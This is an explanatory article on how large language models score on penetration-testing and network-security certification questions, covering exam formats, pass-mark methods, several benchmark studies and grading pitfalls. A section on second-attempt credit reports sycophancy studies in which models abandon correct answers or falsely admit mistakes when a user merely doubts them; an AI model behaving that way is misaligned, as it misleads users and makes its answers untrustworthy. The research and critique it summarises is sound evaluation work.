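# Can Large Language Models Pass Offensive-Security Certifications, and What Do the Results Measure?

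## What offensive-security certifications test

Offensive-security certifications are credentials for people who break into computer systems with the owner's permission. Some certification exams consist of multiple-choice questions. In others, the candidate has a day or more to break into a set of machines and must then write a report on the work. Since 2023, researchers have put questions from such exams to large language models and have reported passing scores. Judging those scores requires knowing what a human candidate has to do to earn the same certificate.

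### The job and the certificate

Most holders of these certifications work, or hope to work, as penetration testers. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find and report its weaknesses. The exam outline for *PenTest+*, a certification from the American body CompTIA, gives a fair picture of how the work divides up. Engagement management makes up 13% of the exam and includes agreeing with the client what the tester may attack and when, obtaining written authorisation, and reporting. Reconnaissance, which means finding out what machines and services exist, makes up 21%. Finding weaknesses and checking that they are real makes up 17%, and attacks account for 35%. The last 14% covers what a tester does after breaking in, such as moving from the first machine to others on the same network.

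At the end of a penetration test, the client receives a written report. Salesforce's training module *Report Penetration Test Findings* lists the usual contents: an executive summary, the method, each weakness with how the tester exploited it and what damage it could do, and fixes in order of priority.

An employer who hires a penetration tester lets a near-stranger attack the company's systems and has few ways to check that person's skill beforehand. Certifications are meant to provide some evidence of it. EC-Council's *Certified Ethical Hacker*, which describes the best-known written exam in the field (CEH), says one purpose of the credential is to inform the public that holders meet a minimum standard. A certificate can also help meet a formal requirement for some jobs. CompTIA advertises that PenTest+ complies with ISO 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people,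 and that it corresponds to work roles under the US Defense Department's rules for its cyber workforce.

### Written exams and practical exams

A written exam consists mostly of multiple-choice questions. In a practical exam, the candidate must break into machines and, usually, document how. The table gives the certifying bodies' published formats. GIAC runs the GPEN (GIAC Penetration Tester). The figures for the practical exams come from EC-Council's *Certified Ethical Hacker (Practical)*, OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020, last edited April 2026), and Hack The Box's *Launching HTB CPTS* (2022).

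| Exam | What the candidate faces | Time | Pass mark | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEH (312-50) | 125 multiple-choice questions | 4 hours | 60% to 85%, depending on the version | No |
| PenTest+ (PT0-003) | At most 90 questions, some performance-based | 165 minutes | 750 on a scale of 100 to 900 | No |
| GPEN | 82 questions, some hands-on | 3 hours | 73% | No |
| CEH Practical | 20 challenges on live virtual machines | 6 hours | 60% to 85%, depending on the version | None listed |
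| OSCP+ | 6 machines | 23 hours 45 minutes | 70 of 100 points | Yes, within a further 24 hours |
| CPTS | A simulated company network | 10 days, report included | A minimum number of points | Yes |

Of the three exams at the top, only the CEH consists entirely of written questions. ECPI University's *About the Certified Ethical Hacker Exam (312-50)* describes them as multiple-choice, with one or more correct answers, and candidates have a little under two minutes for each. PenTest+ also includes performance-based questions, which, according to Infosec Institute's *CompTIA PenTest+ exam details and process*, test problem-solving in a simulated environment. GPEN goes further, with tasks that candidates complete on virtual machines using real security tools. It is also open book, so candidates can look up commands they have forgotten.

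OffSec's OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional) is the practical exam that people in the field talk about most. OffSec introduced the current format, under the name OSCP+, on 1 November 2024. According to HackerDNA's *OSCP+ Roadmap 2026*, anyone who passes now receives both the old OSCP, which never expires, and the OSCP+, which expires after three years.

The candidate connects to a private network with six target machines. Three are independent and worth 20 points each, with 10 for gaining access as an ordinary user and 10 for privilege escalation, which means turning that access into full administrative control. The other three form a set worth 40 points in total and run on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers. OffSec provides a username and password for this set, as if an attacker had already stolen one employee's login.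 The candidate proves each success by reading a small text file from a command line on the machine itself and taking a screenshot that shows both the file's contents and the machine's network address.

Under this scoring, a candidate who takes complete control of all three stand-alone machines but earns no points on the Active Directory set has 60 points and fails. A candidate who completes the Active Directory set passes with 70 points, even with only ordinary-user access on the three stand-alone machines.

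Candidates then write a report that must let a technically competent reader repeat every attack step by step. OffSec deducts points for inadequate documentation, up to all of the points for a machine, so a candidate can break into enough machines and still fail.

The CEH Practical is less demanding. It sets twenty challenges in six hours, or 18 minutes each, compared with nearly four hours per machine in the OSCP+, though OffSec expects candidates to sleep for some of that time. The CPTS (Certified Penetration Testing Specialist), from the training company Hack The Box, is at the other end of the range. Candidates must first finish 28 course modules. They then receive a letter of engagement, as a hired tester would, and have ten days to attack the network and write a commercial-quality report with advice on fixes. An instructor checks the points and then reads the report, and a candidate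 with enough points but a poor report does not earn the certificate. *Academy Certifications*, a Hack The Box help page by Diablo, gives the threshold only as a minimum number of points. Two accounts by people who sat the exam, one by thekeym4ker and the other titled *HTB CPTS Exam Review*, put it at 12 of 14 flags, which are secret strings planted on machines as proof of entry.

### How a pass mark is set

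For exams made of questions, the classic procedure is the Angoff method, which bears the name of the American psychometrician William Angoff. A panel of experts pictures a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, each expert estimates the probability that this borderline candidate would get it right. With $N$ questions, $J$ experts, and $p_{ij}$ for expert $j$'s estimate on question $i$, the pass mark, counted in correct answers, is

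$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}p_{ij}.$$

The pass mark is the sum of the experts' average estimates for each question. In an invented example, the estimates average 0.64 per question on one version of a 125-question exam and 0.80 on an easier version, so the pass marks are 80 and 100 correct answers. Someone with 90 correct answers would pass the harder version but fail the easier one. This is fair if the experts judged well, because both marks then represent the same level of competence.

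EC-Council describes a similar process for the CEH but doesn't name a method. It keeps several versions of the exam, tries each out on a sample group under a committee of experts, rates the difficulty of every question, and combines the ratings into a "cut score" for that version. Cut scores therefore range from 60% to 85%. GIAC attributes its 73% to a "psychometric standard-setting study" and applies the figure to exam versions released since 12 July 2025. CompTIA's 750 is a scaled score, so dividing it by 900 doesn't give a percentage of questions. Scaling lets a certifying body report results from easier and harder versions in the same units. OffSec doesn't explain in its exam guide how it chose 70 points.

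A chatbot that scores 75% on a set of CEH questions has not clearly passed, since 75% is enough on some versions of the exam and too little on others. The experts' estimates also assume human candidates, and a person who can name the right tool for a job has often used it. A language model may have read many descriptions of the tool without ever running it.

### One port scan, two exams

A small example shows how much the two kinds of exam differ. Computers accept network connections through numbered ports, and a web server normally listens on port 80 or 443. A tester who meets an unfamiliar machine begins by finding out which ports are open.

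A written exam might include a multiple-choice question on which tool finds the open ports on a remote machine, with Nmap, John the Ripper, Hashcat and Aircrack-ng as the options. Nmap is a port scanner, John the Ripper and Hashcat crack passwords, and Aircrack-ng attacks wireless networks. Anyone who has read an introductory chapter can answer correctly in a few seconds, and a random guess has a one-in-four chance of being right.

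Running the network scanner Nmap is only the first step in a practical exam. If the scan finds a web server, a file-sharing service and a remote login, the candidate must decide which to work on for the next two hours. Suppose the candidate chooses the web server, identifies the website's software and version, and finds a published exploit (a program that takes advantage of a known weakness). The exploit fails because it was written for a slightly different set-up, so the candidate edits it, tries again and gets a command line as an ordinary user, which earns 10 points on OffSec's scale. The candidate then needs administrator access. The machine might run a script every few minutes with administrator rights that ordinary users can edit, but the candidate has to notice this. The candidate must also collect the second proof file, take screenshots, and document every command, including the changes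 to the exploit and the reasons for them. A sensible plan earns no marks, and the control panel where OSCP+ candidates paste the contents of the proof files doesn't show whether an entry is correct.

A failed step in a break-in can also matter more than a wrong answer in a written exam. In a written exam each question counts separately, so a candidate who is right 80% of the time scores about 80%. A break-in succeeds only if every step does. If it takes five steps, and the candidate has an 80% chance at each, the chance of getting through is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. This understates the real chance, because a candidate can retry a failed step, and much of a penetration tester's skill lies in noticing that a step has failed and thinking of another way. A multiple-choice exam gives very little information about that skill.

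### What it takes for a model to sit an exam

To test a chatbot on a written exam, someone only has to paste in the questions and compare its answers with a key. But a chatbot without tools cannot do the hands-on parts of GPEN or the simulations in PenTest+, so its score on either covers only part of the exam.

The real questions are hard to obtain as well. EC-Council's certification policies include a non-disclosure agreement, OffSec's *Academic Policy* treats everything about the exam machines as confidential, and GIAC never includes actual exam questions in its practice tests. Researchers testing a chatbot therefore normally use practice questions, textbook questions, or exam dumps, which are public collections of questions and answers said to come from a real exam.

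A chatbot alone cannot take a practical exam because it cannot send packets to a machine. It can advise a person who types the commands and reports the results, but then the person is doing part of the exam, and it is hard to tell whose skill the result reflects. An agent can attempt the exam without that help. It is a language model connected to software, called the scaffold, that runs the model's commands on an attacking computer and returns the output as text. The model then writes the next command, and this cycle may repeat several hundred times. The scaffold also supplies the tools, memory and standing instructions, so two agents built on the same model with different scaffolds can perform quite differently.

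### Whether candidates may use AI

ITPro's *Offensive Security bans use of ChatGPT in cyber security certification exams* reported the first version of OffSec's chatbot ban, which came soon after the programmers' forum Stack Overflow prohibited chatbot-written answers. The current policy forbids chatbots and language models in all OffSec exams except the OSEE, an advanced exam in exploit development. OffSec's reasons are that a chatbot counts as third-party help and that typing exam material into one discloses it to a third party. Candidates don't have to turn off AI features that work without prompting, such as Google's search summaries. SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025) warns candidates that they also may not use a model to draft or polish the exam report. The penalties for breaking OffSec's academic rules are the loss of all OffSec certificates and exclusion for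 life.

Besides the chatbot rule, an agent would break OffSec's ban on automatic exploitation tools and mass vulnerability scanners in the OSCP+. The ban is there because the exam is meant to test the candidate's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses, not at automating the work. OffSec also forbids taking the exam for someone else. Under these rules no model can legitimately earn an OSCP, so the claim that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, passed it must refer to something other than a regular sitting.

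By contrast, OffSec designed its AI Red Teamer exam (OSAI) for "the active use of AI" at every stage. Candidates have 24 hours to attack a simulated company that uses AI systems, and they need 75 of 100 points to pass. OffSec warns that candidates who don't use AI will probably find the exam extremely hard. *AI Tools and Certification Exams*, from the certifying body TCM Security, permits AI during an exam if candidates disclose how they used it and the work shows their own understanding.

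Hack The Box's *User Agreement* (2026), in force since 1 April, forbids anyone to use its content to train, evaluate or benchmark an AI model without a separate written agreement. However, Smith (2025) reported in *Hack The Box Launches AI Cyber Range for Enterprise Readiness* that the company has opened a cyber range, a simulated network for attack and defence exercises, where customers can test autonomous agents.

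## Chatbots on written security exams

In 2023, researchers at the University of Missouri and Amrita University in India tested OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) on questions from the CEH exam. The study, by Raman, Calyam and Achuthan, appeared in *Computers & Security* in 2024. According to GovTech's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini Pass Ethical Hacking Exams*, ChatGPT reached a "cumulative accuracy" of 80.8% and Bard 82.6%.

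Whenever a chatbot got a question wrong, the researchers asked "are you sure?" and recorded its second answer. If the cumulative figures include answers corrected this way, they are too high, since a human candidate gets no such hint. The researchers also asked for an explanation of every answer and assessed how comprehensive, clear and concise the responses were. Both chatbots did well on all three. When asked about the man-in-the-middle attack, in which a third party intercepts the communication between two systems, both explained it correctly and suggested protections.

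Prasad Calyam, one of the researchers, said that both chatbots had passed. Their scores would be enough across most of the range of CEH pass marks, but neither reaches the 85% that some versions require.

GovTech does not give the model versions or the number of questions. In late 2023, "ChatGPT" could mean GPT-3.5, which was free, or GPT-4, a much stronger model for paying users. If the two chatbots made their mistakes independently, it would take about 3,700 questions to distinguish a gap of 1.8 percentage points from chance at the usual threshold of two standard errors. A whole CEH exam has 125, so it would be unwise to conclude that Bard was better.

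Calyam thought the chatbots could help people learn the basics, or give a small company a first idea of what was wrong before it called an expert. But they also gave wrong answers, and he said that "in cybersecurity, there's no room for error". He worried that a company would follow bad advice, believe it had fixed a problem, and remain vulnerable.

Noever and Ciolino reported in *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset* (2023) that GPT-3.5 scored 100% on the OSCP, but the OSCP is a practical exam with no set of questions to score.

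### Facts and concepts

The CEH figures are single percentages, so they don't show which questions the chatbots got wrong. Tann, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave more detail in *Using Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Capture-The-Flag Challenges and Certification Questions*. In July 2023 they tested ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 238 questions from a public bank for five certifications from Cisco, the network equipment maker. One certification was at associate level (CCNA), three were at professional level (CCNP) and one was at expert level (CCIE).

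Two experts independently sorted the questions into factual and conceptual ones. The answer to a factual question is something one can simply know, such as which authentication mechanism is available to OSPFv3, a protocol that routers use to exchange routes. A conceptual question requires some working out. One example asks for the smallest single route that covers four networks connected to a router, 10.1.1.0 to 10.1.4.0. The networks differ only in their third number, which runs from 1 to 4. In binary, these numbers are 001, 010, 011 and 100. They differ from the third-last digit onwards, so the combined route can fix only the 21 address digits before it, which gives 10.1.0.0/21.

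The researchers also separated questions with one correct answer from questions that could require several, and published the percentage of correct answers for each group. The table below converts these percentages into counts and adds them up.

| Exam | Factual, one answer | Conceptual, one answer | Factual, several answers | Conceptual, several answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCNA | 18 of 22 | 10 of 19 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 34 of 55 (62%) |
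| CCNP SENSS | 9 of 13 | 15 of 24 | 6 of 14 | 3 of 7 | 33 of 58 (57%) |
| CCNP SISAS | 5 of 11 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 2 | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| CCNP THR | 12 of 20 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 23 of 38 (61%) |
| CCIE | 33 of 40 | 13 of 23 | none | none | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| All five | 77 of 106 (73%) | 44 of 78 (56%) | 16 of 33 (48%) | 9 of 21 (43%) | 146 of 238 (61%) |

ChatGPT got 73% of factual questions and 56% of conceptual questions right when they had one correct answer. The gap is fairly convincing over all five exams, although it disappears on one (THR). On questions with several correct answers, the scores are lower and the gap is too small to mean much with so few questions.

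ChatGPT also did best on the expert exam, the CCIE. This is partly because the CCIE set had no questions with several correct answers, but on single-answer questions alone, ChatGPT still scored 73% on the CCIE and 68% on the CCNA. Cisco's levels reflect how hard the material is for people to learn, and ChatGPT's results did not follow that order.

Tann and colleagues suggest three reasons for ChatGPT's weakness on conceptual questions: it lacked up-to-date knowledge of the industry, it could not reason logically, and its training data contained little about security. They did not test any of these. Outdated knowledge and a lack of security training data should have hurt the factual answers as well, so of the three, only the inability to reason accounts for the gap. A smaller problem is that the experts put ambiguous questions in the conceptual group, and some of those may simply have been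 bad questions.

The same paper includes a hands-on test with seven capture-the-flag challenges, in which a participant exploits a weakness in a system to find a flag. A person ran the commands and a chatbot gave advice. ChatGPT solved six, Bard two and Microsoft's Bing one. ChatGPT's success rate was higher than the 61% it scored on exam questions, but the person's decisions contributed to it. In a challenge involving a web server, ChatGPT supplied useful knowledge at each stage, but the person chose the tool, the vulnerability and the target. The person first asked how to use Nikto, a scanner that the challenge text had already recommended, then ran the scan and pasted the output into ChatGPT, which named two known vulnerabilities. The person picked one and asked for an example command that would use it to display a particular file.

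### Certifications that are not about hacking

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) credits Tann and colleagues with first showing that language models could pass Cisco exams. But the same paper puts the typical pass mark for such exams at around 80%, and ChatGPT scored below that on all five.

Their own study, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, is the most detailed comparison of models on certification questions. It covers 45 models and four sets of questions:

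- 200 questions from Cisco's certifications, on running and securing networks;
- 141 from the NSE certifications of Fortinet, a maker of firewalls, on configuring and managing the company's own products;
- 43 from Fortinet's certification on industrial control systems, the computers that run such things as power grids and water treatment plants;
- 53 on ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for securing those industrial systems.

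These certifications are for people who build, run and protect networks, so none of them is an offensive certification. A person could hold them all without ever having broken into a computer. They cover some things a penetration tester needs to know, such as how network addresses work, and the industrial set includes questions about the default settings of the port scanner Nmap. But good scores are evidence of knowledge about networks and defence, and only indirectly of knowledge about attacks.

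The researchers took the questions from public websites where users share exam material. They removed duplicates, dropped questions that needed an image or asked the candidate to drag items into place, and checked every question and answer key by hand, correcting or deleting the doubtful ones. Dropping the image questions may not have changed the better models' scores much. The same group's earlier paper, *Evaluating LLMs in Cybersecurity Knowledge*, reported that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about as accurate on exam questions with images as on text questions.

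Each model saw five example questions from the same field before the one it had to answer. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose every right option and no wrong ones. For comparison, the researchers ran two older question sets on general computer security, CyberMetric80 and the Computer Security part of MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. The table gives percentage scores for eight of the models and the best score by any of the 45.

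| Model | Cisco | Fortinet NSE | Fortinet industrial | ISA/IEC 62443 | CyberMetric80 | MMLU Computer Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0 | 51.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.8 | 58.2 | 86.5 | 68.3 | 96.2 | 85.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 59.6 | 83.7 | 81.1 | 95.0 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 82.0 | 62.4 | 79.1 | 77.4 | 95.0 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5 | 61.7 | 86.0 | 73.6 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
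| Kimi K2 | 86.5 | 61.0 | 83.7 | 77.4 | 97.5 | 87.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 89.5 | 62.4 | 76.7 | 73.6 | 97.5 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5 | 85.5 | 53.2 | 88.4 | 69.8 | 97.5 | 88.0 |
| Best of 45 | 91.5 | 62.4 | 88.4 | 81.1 | 100.0 | 91.0 |

On the Cisco questions, 14 of the 45 models reached 80%. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 67%, close to ChatGPT's 61% on Tann and colleagues' questions in 2023, which is some evidence that the two sets are roughly similar in difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, got 91.5%, or 49 more correct answers out of 200 than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2023 Cisco result is therefore out of date, since the chatbot that failed all five exams has successors that would comfortably pass.

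Keppler and colleagues call the 80% line a "human expert baseline" and say in their summary that leading models have reached the level of human experts in general networking and IT security. This goes beyond what they measured, because no human experts answered these questions and the 80% is an assumed pass mark, which represents a borderline candidate rather than an expert. The questions are also not a random sample of a real exam. As the researchers point out, people tend to share questions they found difficult or surprising, so 80% on this collection may be harder to reach than 80% on the exam.

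On the Fortinet NSE questions, by contrast, the best score was 62.4%, shared by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, and scores improved little over time. GPT-5 got 75 of the 141 questions right, two more than GPT-3.5 Turbo and seven fewer than GPT-4o.

Keppler and colleagues think this is because the web, where models get most of their training text, contains plenty about general IT and relatively little proprietary documentation. That is plausible, but the strict scoring probably contributes too. Many of the hard NSE questions ask for more than one option. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time when one of four options is right, but only about 17% of the time when the test-taker must pick the right two out of four, and knowing only one of the two earns nothing. In Tann and colleagues' test, ChatGPT got 66% of the single-answer questions right and only 46% of the others. A set with many multiple-answer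 questions will produce lower scores even if the model knows the subject equally well.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 80% pass mark on ISA/IEC 62443, with 43 of 53 questions right, the minimum needed to pass. DeepSeek v3 and Kimi K2 each got 41. The researchers write that performance "collapses" on this set, which seems too strong. With 53 questions, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, so the difference between the one pass and the two narrow failures means little. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet's lower score of 39 is likewise weak evidence that it knows less about the standard than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores were clearly worse on Fortinet's own products than on ISA/IEC 62443, although the researchers call ISA/IEC 62443 the most specialised of the sets.

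### When a question set becomes too easy

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates good ones from better ones. CyberMetric80 is clearly saturated. Its makers used language models to help generate its 80 questions from standards, research papers and similar documents, and human experts checked the quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 76 correctly and GPT-5 answered 78. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 (one whose files anyone can download and run), got the only perfect score, but this doesn't show that it knows more about security than GPT-5. Even Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, got 84%.

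The CyberMetric80 and Fortinet NSE columns both show the percentage of multiple-choice security questions that the same models answered correctly. A reader who saw only the CyberMetric80 column would conclude that models had mastered computer security by 2023, but the Fortinet NSE column would suggest that they had hardly improved since. A headline like "AI scores 95% on a security exam" is therefore of little use without the name of the exam and the scores of some weaker models on it.

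Keppler and colleagues also count MMLU Computer Security as saturated, but the case is less clear. They write that frontier models "approach or achieve perfect scores" on the two general sets, but the 45 models scored between 68% and 91% on MMLU. Their analysis by difficulty supports the claim better. When they divided the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds, even the smaller models scored close to 100% on the easy and medium thirds, so most of the differences between models come from a few dozen questions. Some of the remaining errors may be due to faulty answer keys, in which case a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%.

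The general sets are closer to hacking than the certification sets are. According to the same analysis, the easy MMLU questions include definitions of tools such as Nmap and the basics of buffer overflows, a classic software flaw. The hard CyberMetric80 questions include the exact command options for a particular type of Nmap scan. Penetration testers use this knowledge routinely, and it can also be found in manuals.

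### The harder "PRO" version

The researchers made a second version of their question sets, without the easy questions, to get a test that still separates the top models. They removed every question that at least two of three small models (Ministral 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B) answered correctly.

| Question set | Original | Removed | Left in PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 200 | 109 | 91 |
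| Fortinet NSE | 141 | 55 | 86 |
| Fortinet industrial | 43 | 29 | 14 |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | 53 | 24 | 29 |

About half of all the certification questions were easy by this rule. Some of them will have gone by luck. If three models guess at random on a question with four options and one right answer, the chance that at least two of them are right is

$$3\cdot\left(\tfrac14\right)^2\cdot\tfrac34+\left(\tfrac14\right)^3=\tfrac{10}{64}\approx 16\%.$$

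So the filter would remove about one such question in six even if the small models knew nothing at all.

Every model the researchers tested scored lower on the PRO version. The top ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, lost little. Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lost 25 percentage points, and Ministral 3B fell from an average of 62% to 18%. Ministral 3B's drop is less informative because it is one of the three filter models. The filter kept only questions that at most one of the three answered correctly, so their average score on the PRO version cannot exceed 33%. Qwen2.5 7B had no part in the filtering, so its drop is better evidence that the remaining questions are harder.

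Filtering has two drawbacks. It leaves only 14 questions in the PRO version of Fortinet's industrial set, so a single answer changes the score by about seven points. It also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model trained well on the subject will give a different answer from the key. The researchers checked the keys by hand but say some errors may remain, and any that do make up about twice as large a share of the PRO version as of the original.

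### What makes a question hard for a model

Keppler and colleagues also tried to find out why some questions are harder than others. They ranked the questions in each set by the share of models that answered correctly, divided them into three equal groups, and had GPT-5 describe how the groups differed based on examples from each. According to GPT-5, easy questions test a single well-known fact, such as what a web application firewall is for. Medium questions require applying a principle to a situation, such as interpreting a set of error counters. Hard questions depend on the exact wording of a standard or on the details of one vendor's products, such as which of two conflicting rules takes precedence on a Fortinet device.

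The researchers tested these descriptions by having GPT-5 use them to sort unseen questions into the three groups. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of questions assigned to a group that belong there with the share of the group's questions that the model found. Random sorting would score 33.3%. The best descriptions scored 39.0% on average, while descriptions that GPT-5 had written without knowing which questions were hard scored 36.7%. The descriptions therefore contain some information about difficulty, but not much, and the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between runs.

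The account of the hardest questions fits the scores on whole sets, where models scored lowest on Fortinet's products. It also qualifies the earlier finding that ChatGPT did better on factual questions than on conceptual ones in 2023. The hardest questions for later models are often factual, such as those about the default setting of one feature or the name of one phase in a standard. A factual question is easy for a model only if many people have written about the fact.

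This suggests that a model should do well on hacking-exam questions about famous attacks and popular tools such as Nmap, which has been in use for decades and has many tutorials. A question about an unusual product on a client's network would be more like the Fortinet questions.

A model's size matters less to its score than it used to. Qwen3 14B, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), averaged about 70% over the four certification sets, the same as Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost thirty times larger. Keppler and colleagues attribute this to better training methods, especially better selection of training data. However, Google's Gemma 3 models did worse on average than Gemma 2, and Meta's Llama 4 showed no improvement over Llama 3.

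### Newer models on hacking exams

The newest models tested in *CyberCertBench*, GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 models, came out in 2025 and have since had several successors. The benchmark contains no CEH, PenTest+ or GPEN questions. The paper mentions OCCULT, a set of multiple-choice questions on offensive tactics, but the models were not tested on it.

Public scores on CEH, PenTest+ or GPEN questions for models from 2025 and 2026 are very scarce. The closest result is for Security+, CompTIA's general entry-level security certification, which is not an offensive exam. OwnYourAI's *Quality Assessment of Generative AI in Cybersecurity Certification*, a company's summary of a study, gives scores on 183 questions of 93.44% (171 correct) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91.26% (167) for a Copilot model and 90.16% (165) for ChatGPT-5. The differences were not statistically significant. The second model appears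 in the summary as "Copilot-2.5 Pro", which looks like a slip, since Copilot is Microsoft's chatbot and 2.5 Pro is a version of Google's Gemini. It would be better not to rely on the exact figures.

A leading model of 2026 would very likely pass the CEH. Two chatbots scored around 80% on CEH questions in 2023, though second attempts may have helped, and the best scores on Cisco questions have since risen more than twenty points above GPT-3.5's. But this is an inference from other exams, and the Fortinet results suggest that progress on one exam may not carry over to another.

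## How answers are graded and what counts as a pass

A chatbot's score depends on the marking as well as on the answers. If a question has two correct options out of four and a chatbot picks one of them and a wrong one, it scores zero under exact match, the rule Keppler and colleagues used. It might get half a mark under partial credit, and an expert rating its explanation might give it four out of five.

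### Exact match

Exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. A model that judges each option independently and is right 90% of the time would score 90% if graded option by option. On questions with four options, it would score only $0.9^4\approx 66\%$ by exact match, because all four judgments must be right.

Exact match is attractive because markers can't disagree about it, provided they can tell which option the model chose. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, tested ten models on sample exams for privacy professionals. They told each model to give its final answer as a letter in a fixed format, extracted the letter, and checked some answers by hand, especially the oddly phrased ones. Without such checks, a correct answer in the wrong format may be marked wrong.

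### Ratings by experts

The CEH study also rated the chatbots' responses for comprehensiveness, clarity and conciseness. *Evaluating human resources management literacy* (Raman, Venugopalan and Kamal, 2024), a related study with the same lead author, describes how such ratings work. It tested GPT-4 and Bard on 134 questions from a human resources certification. Two of its statistical tests are labelled "comprehensiveness" and "conciseness", although it measured neither quality, which suggests that the two studies shared a template.

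Two business school lecturers read every explanation and rated its accuracy, relevance and clarity from 1 to 5. A third settled disagreements. ChatGPT's explanations averaged 4.86 for accuracy, even though it chose the wrong option on 20 of the 134 questions. The published mean and variance imply that 14 or 15 explanations scored below 5 for accuracy, so at least five of the wrong answers came with an explanation rated "completely accurate".

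The experts may not have made a mistake, because an explanation can describe a tool correctly and still recommend it for the wrong job. A high rating is therefore evidence of clear writing and true statements, but only weak evidence of right answers. Clarity was the only measure on which the chatbots differed significantly (4.86 for ChatGPT and 4.62 for Bard), so a grade that combined the three ratings would have put ChatGPT ahead mainly for its writing.

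### A model as the judge

Grading free-text answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model to do it. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, a 2024 paper on chatbots that give in to their users, includes templates for asking a model whether an answer matches the known correct one. CyberSecEval, Meta's set of security tests, also uses a model to evaluate free-text answers.

A judge model with an answer key has a fairly easy task because it only has to compare two pieces of text. Without a key, its grading depends on its training data, and the score measures agreement between two models. If both models have the same popular misconception, the judge marks the wrong answer correct. Keppler and colleagues give a similar warning about their use of GPT-5 to describe what makes questions hard, because it may have the same gaps as the models under study.

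Models also check questions before the test is used. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, includes instructions for a "verifier" model that checks each generated multiple-choice question, its answer key and its source text against a list of criteria. If the verifier misses an error in the answer key, the test will penalise every model that gives the right answer.

### Credit for a second answer

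Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each and gets 75 right. A researcher tells it which 25 answers were wrong, and it corrects 8 of them. Its score rises from 75% to 83%, so on an exam version with a pass mark of 80%, it passes only if the corrections count.

Only the 75% is comparable with a human candidate's score, since candidates get no such hint. The eight corrections may not reflect any knowledge. Once the model knows its first choice was wrong, three options remain, so random guessing would fix about eight of the 25 wrong answers.

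In the CEH study, the researchers asked the model "are you sure?", which is a weaker hint than "that is wrong". But if they asked it only after wrong answers, a changed answer could never lower the score. If they had asked it after all 100 answers, switching away from 8 of the 75 correct ones would have erased the model's whole gain.

That could easily happen. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answer. Admitting a mistake isn't the same as giving a new answer, but *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* found that models were more likely to switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one than the reverse. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without new information turned correct answers into wrong ones and did not correct wrong ones.

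A model's answer is also harder to grade after a user has challenged it. *Are You Sure?* (2023) describes an experiment in which a simulated user challenges a model's first answer. In early trials, the researchers could extract a clear answer from more than 95% of first responses but only 82% of responses to the challenge, so they added another message asking the model to confirm its answer.

In the HR study, when asked "are you sure?" after wrong answers, Bard corrected one and remained wrong on 23, while ChatGPT corrected none and remained wrong on 16. Bard's published accuracy of 82.8% is 111 of 134, which leaves 23 wrong answers, so it probably includes the corrected one. ChatGPT's numbers are inconsistent, because it had 20 wrong answers but only 16 recorded follow-ups. GovTech doesn't say whether the CEH scores of 80.8% and 82.6% include corrections. If the chatbots corrected answers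 as rarely as they did in the HR study, both scores are close to first-attempt scores.

### Settings that move a score

Keppler and colleagues showed each model five example questions before the real one. Witherspoon and colleagues showed no examples, but told the model that it was a certified privacy professional taking a high-stakes exam and advised it to eliminate wrong options. Examples demonstrate the format and may also show that a question can have several correct answers, but neither the examples nor the instructions add to the model's knowledge of the subject.

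Witherspoon and colleagues also asked the models to give the final answer before the explanation. A language model produces text in order, so an explanation that comes after the answer cannot improve that answer. The order should matter less for models such as GPT-5 that can reason before they respond.

Randomness is another source of variation. Keppler and colleagues limited it by setting the temperature to zero, but people using a chatbot's website usually can't do that. *Utility of Large Language Models for Health Care Professionals and Patients*, a study with 72 questions on stem cell transplants, found that ChatGPT-3.5 gave consistent responses to 54 of them, or 75%, so the result of a single run of such a chatbot is partly luck. Consistent answers can still be wrong. Bard was consistent on 63 of the 69 questions it answered, but the raters judged only 16 of those 63 responses correct.

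The order of the options can also affect the score, because some models tend to pick a particular letter when they are unsure. Suppose a model is unsure about 30 questions out of 100 and picks C for all of them. It gains 12 points if C is right on 12 of those questions, but only 5 if the options are shuffled so that C is right on 5. Researchers can remove most of this effect by asking each question several times with the options in different orders and averaging the results.

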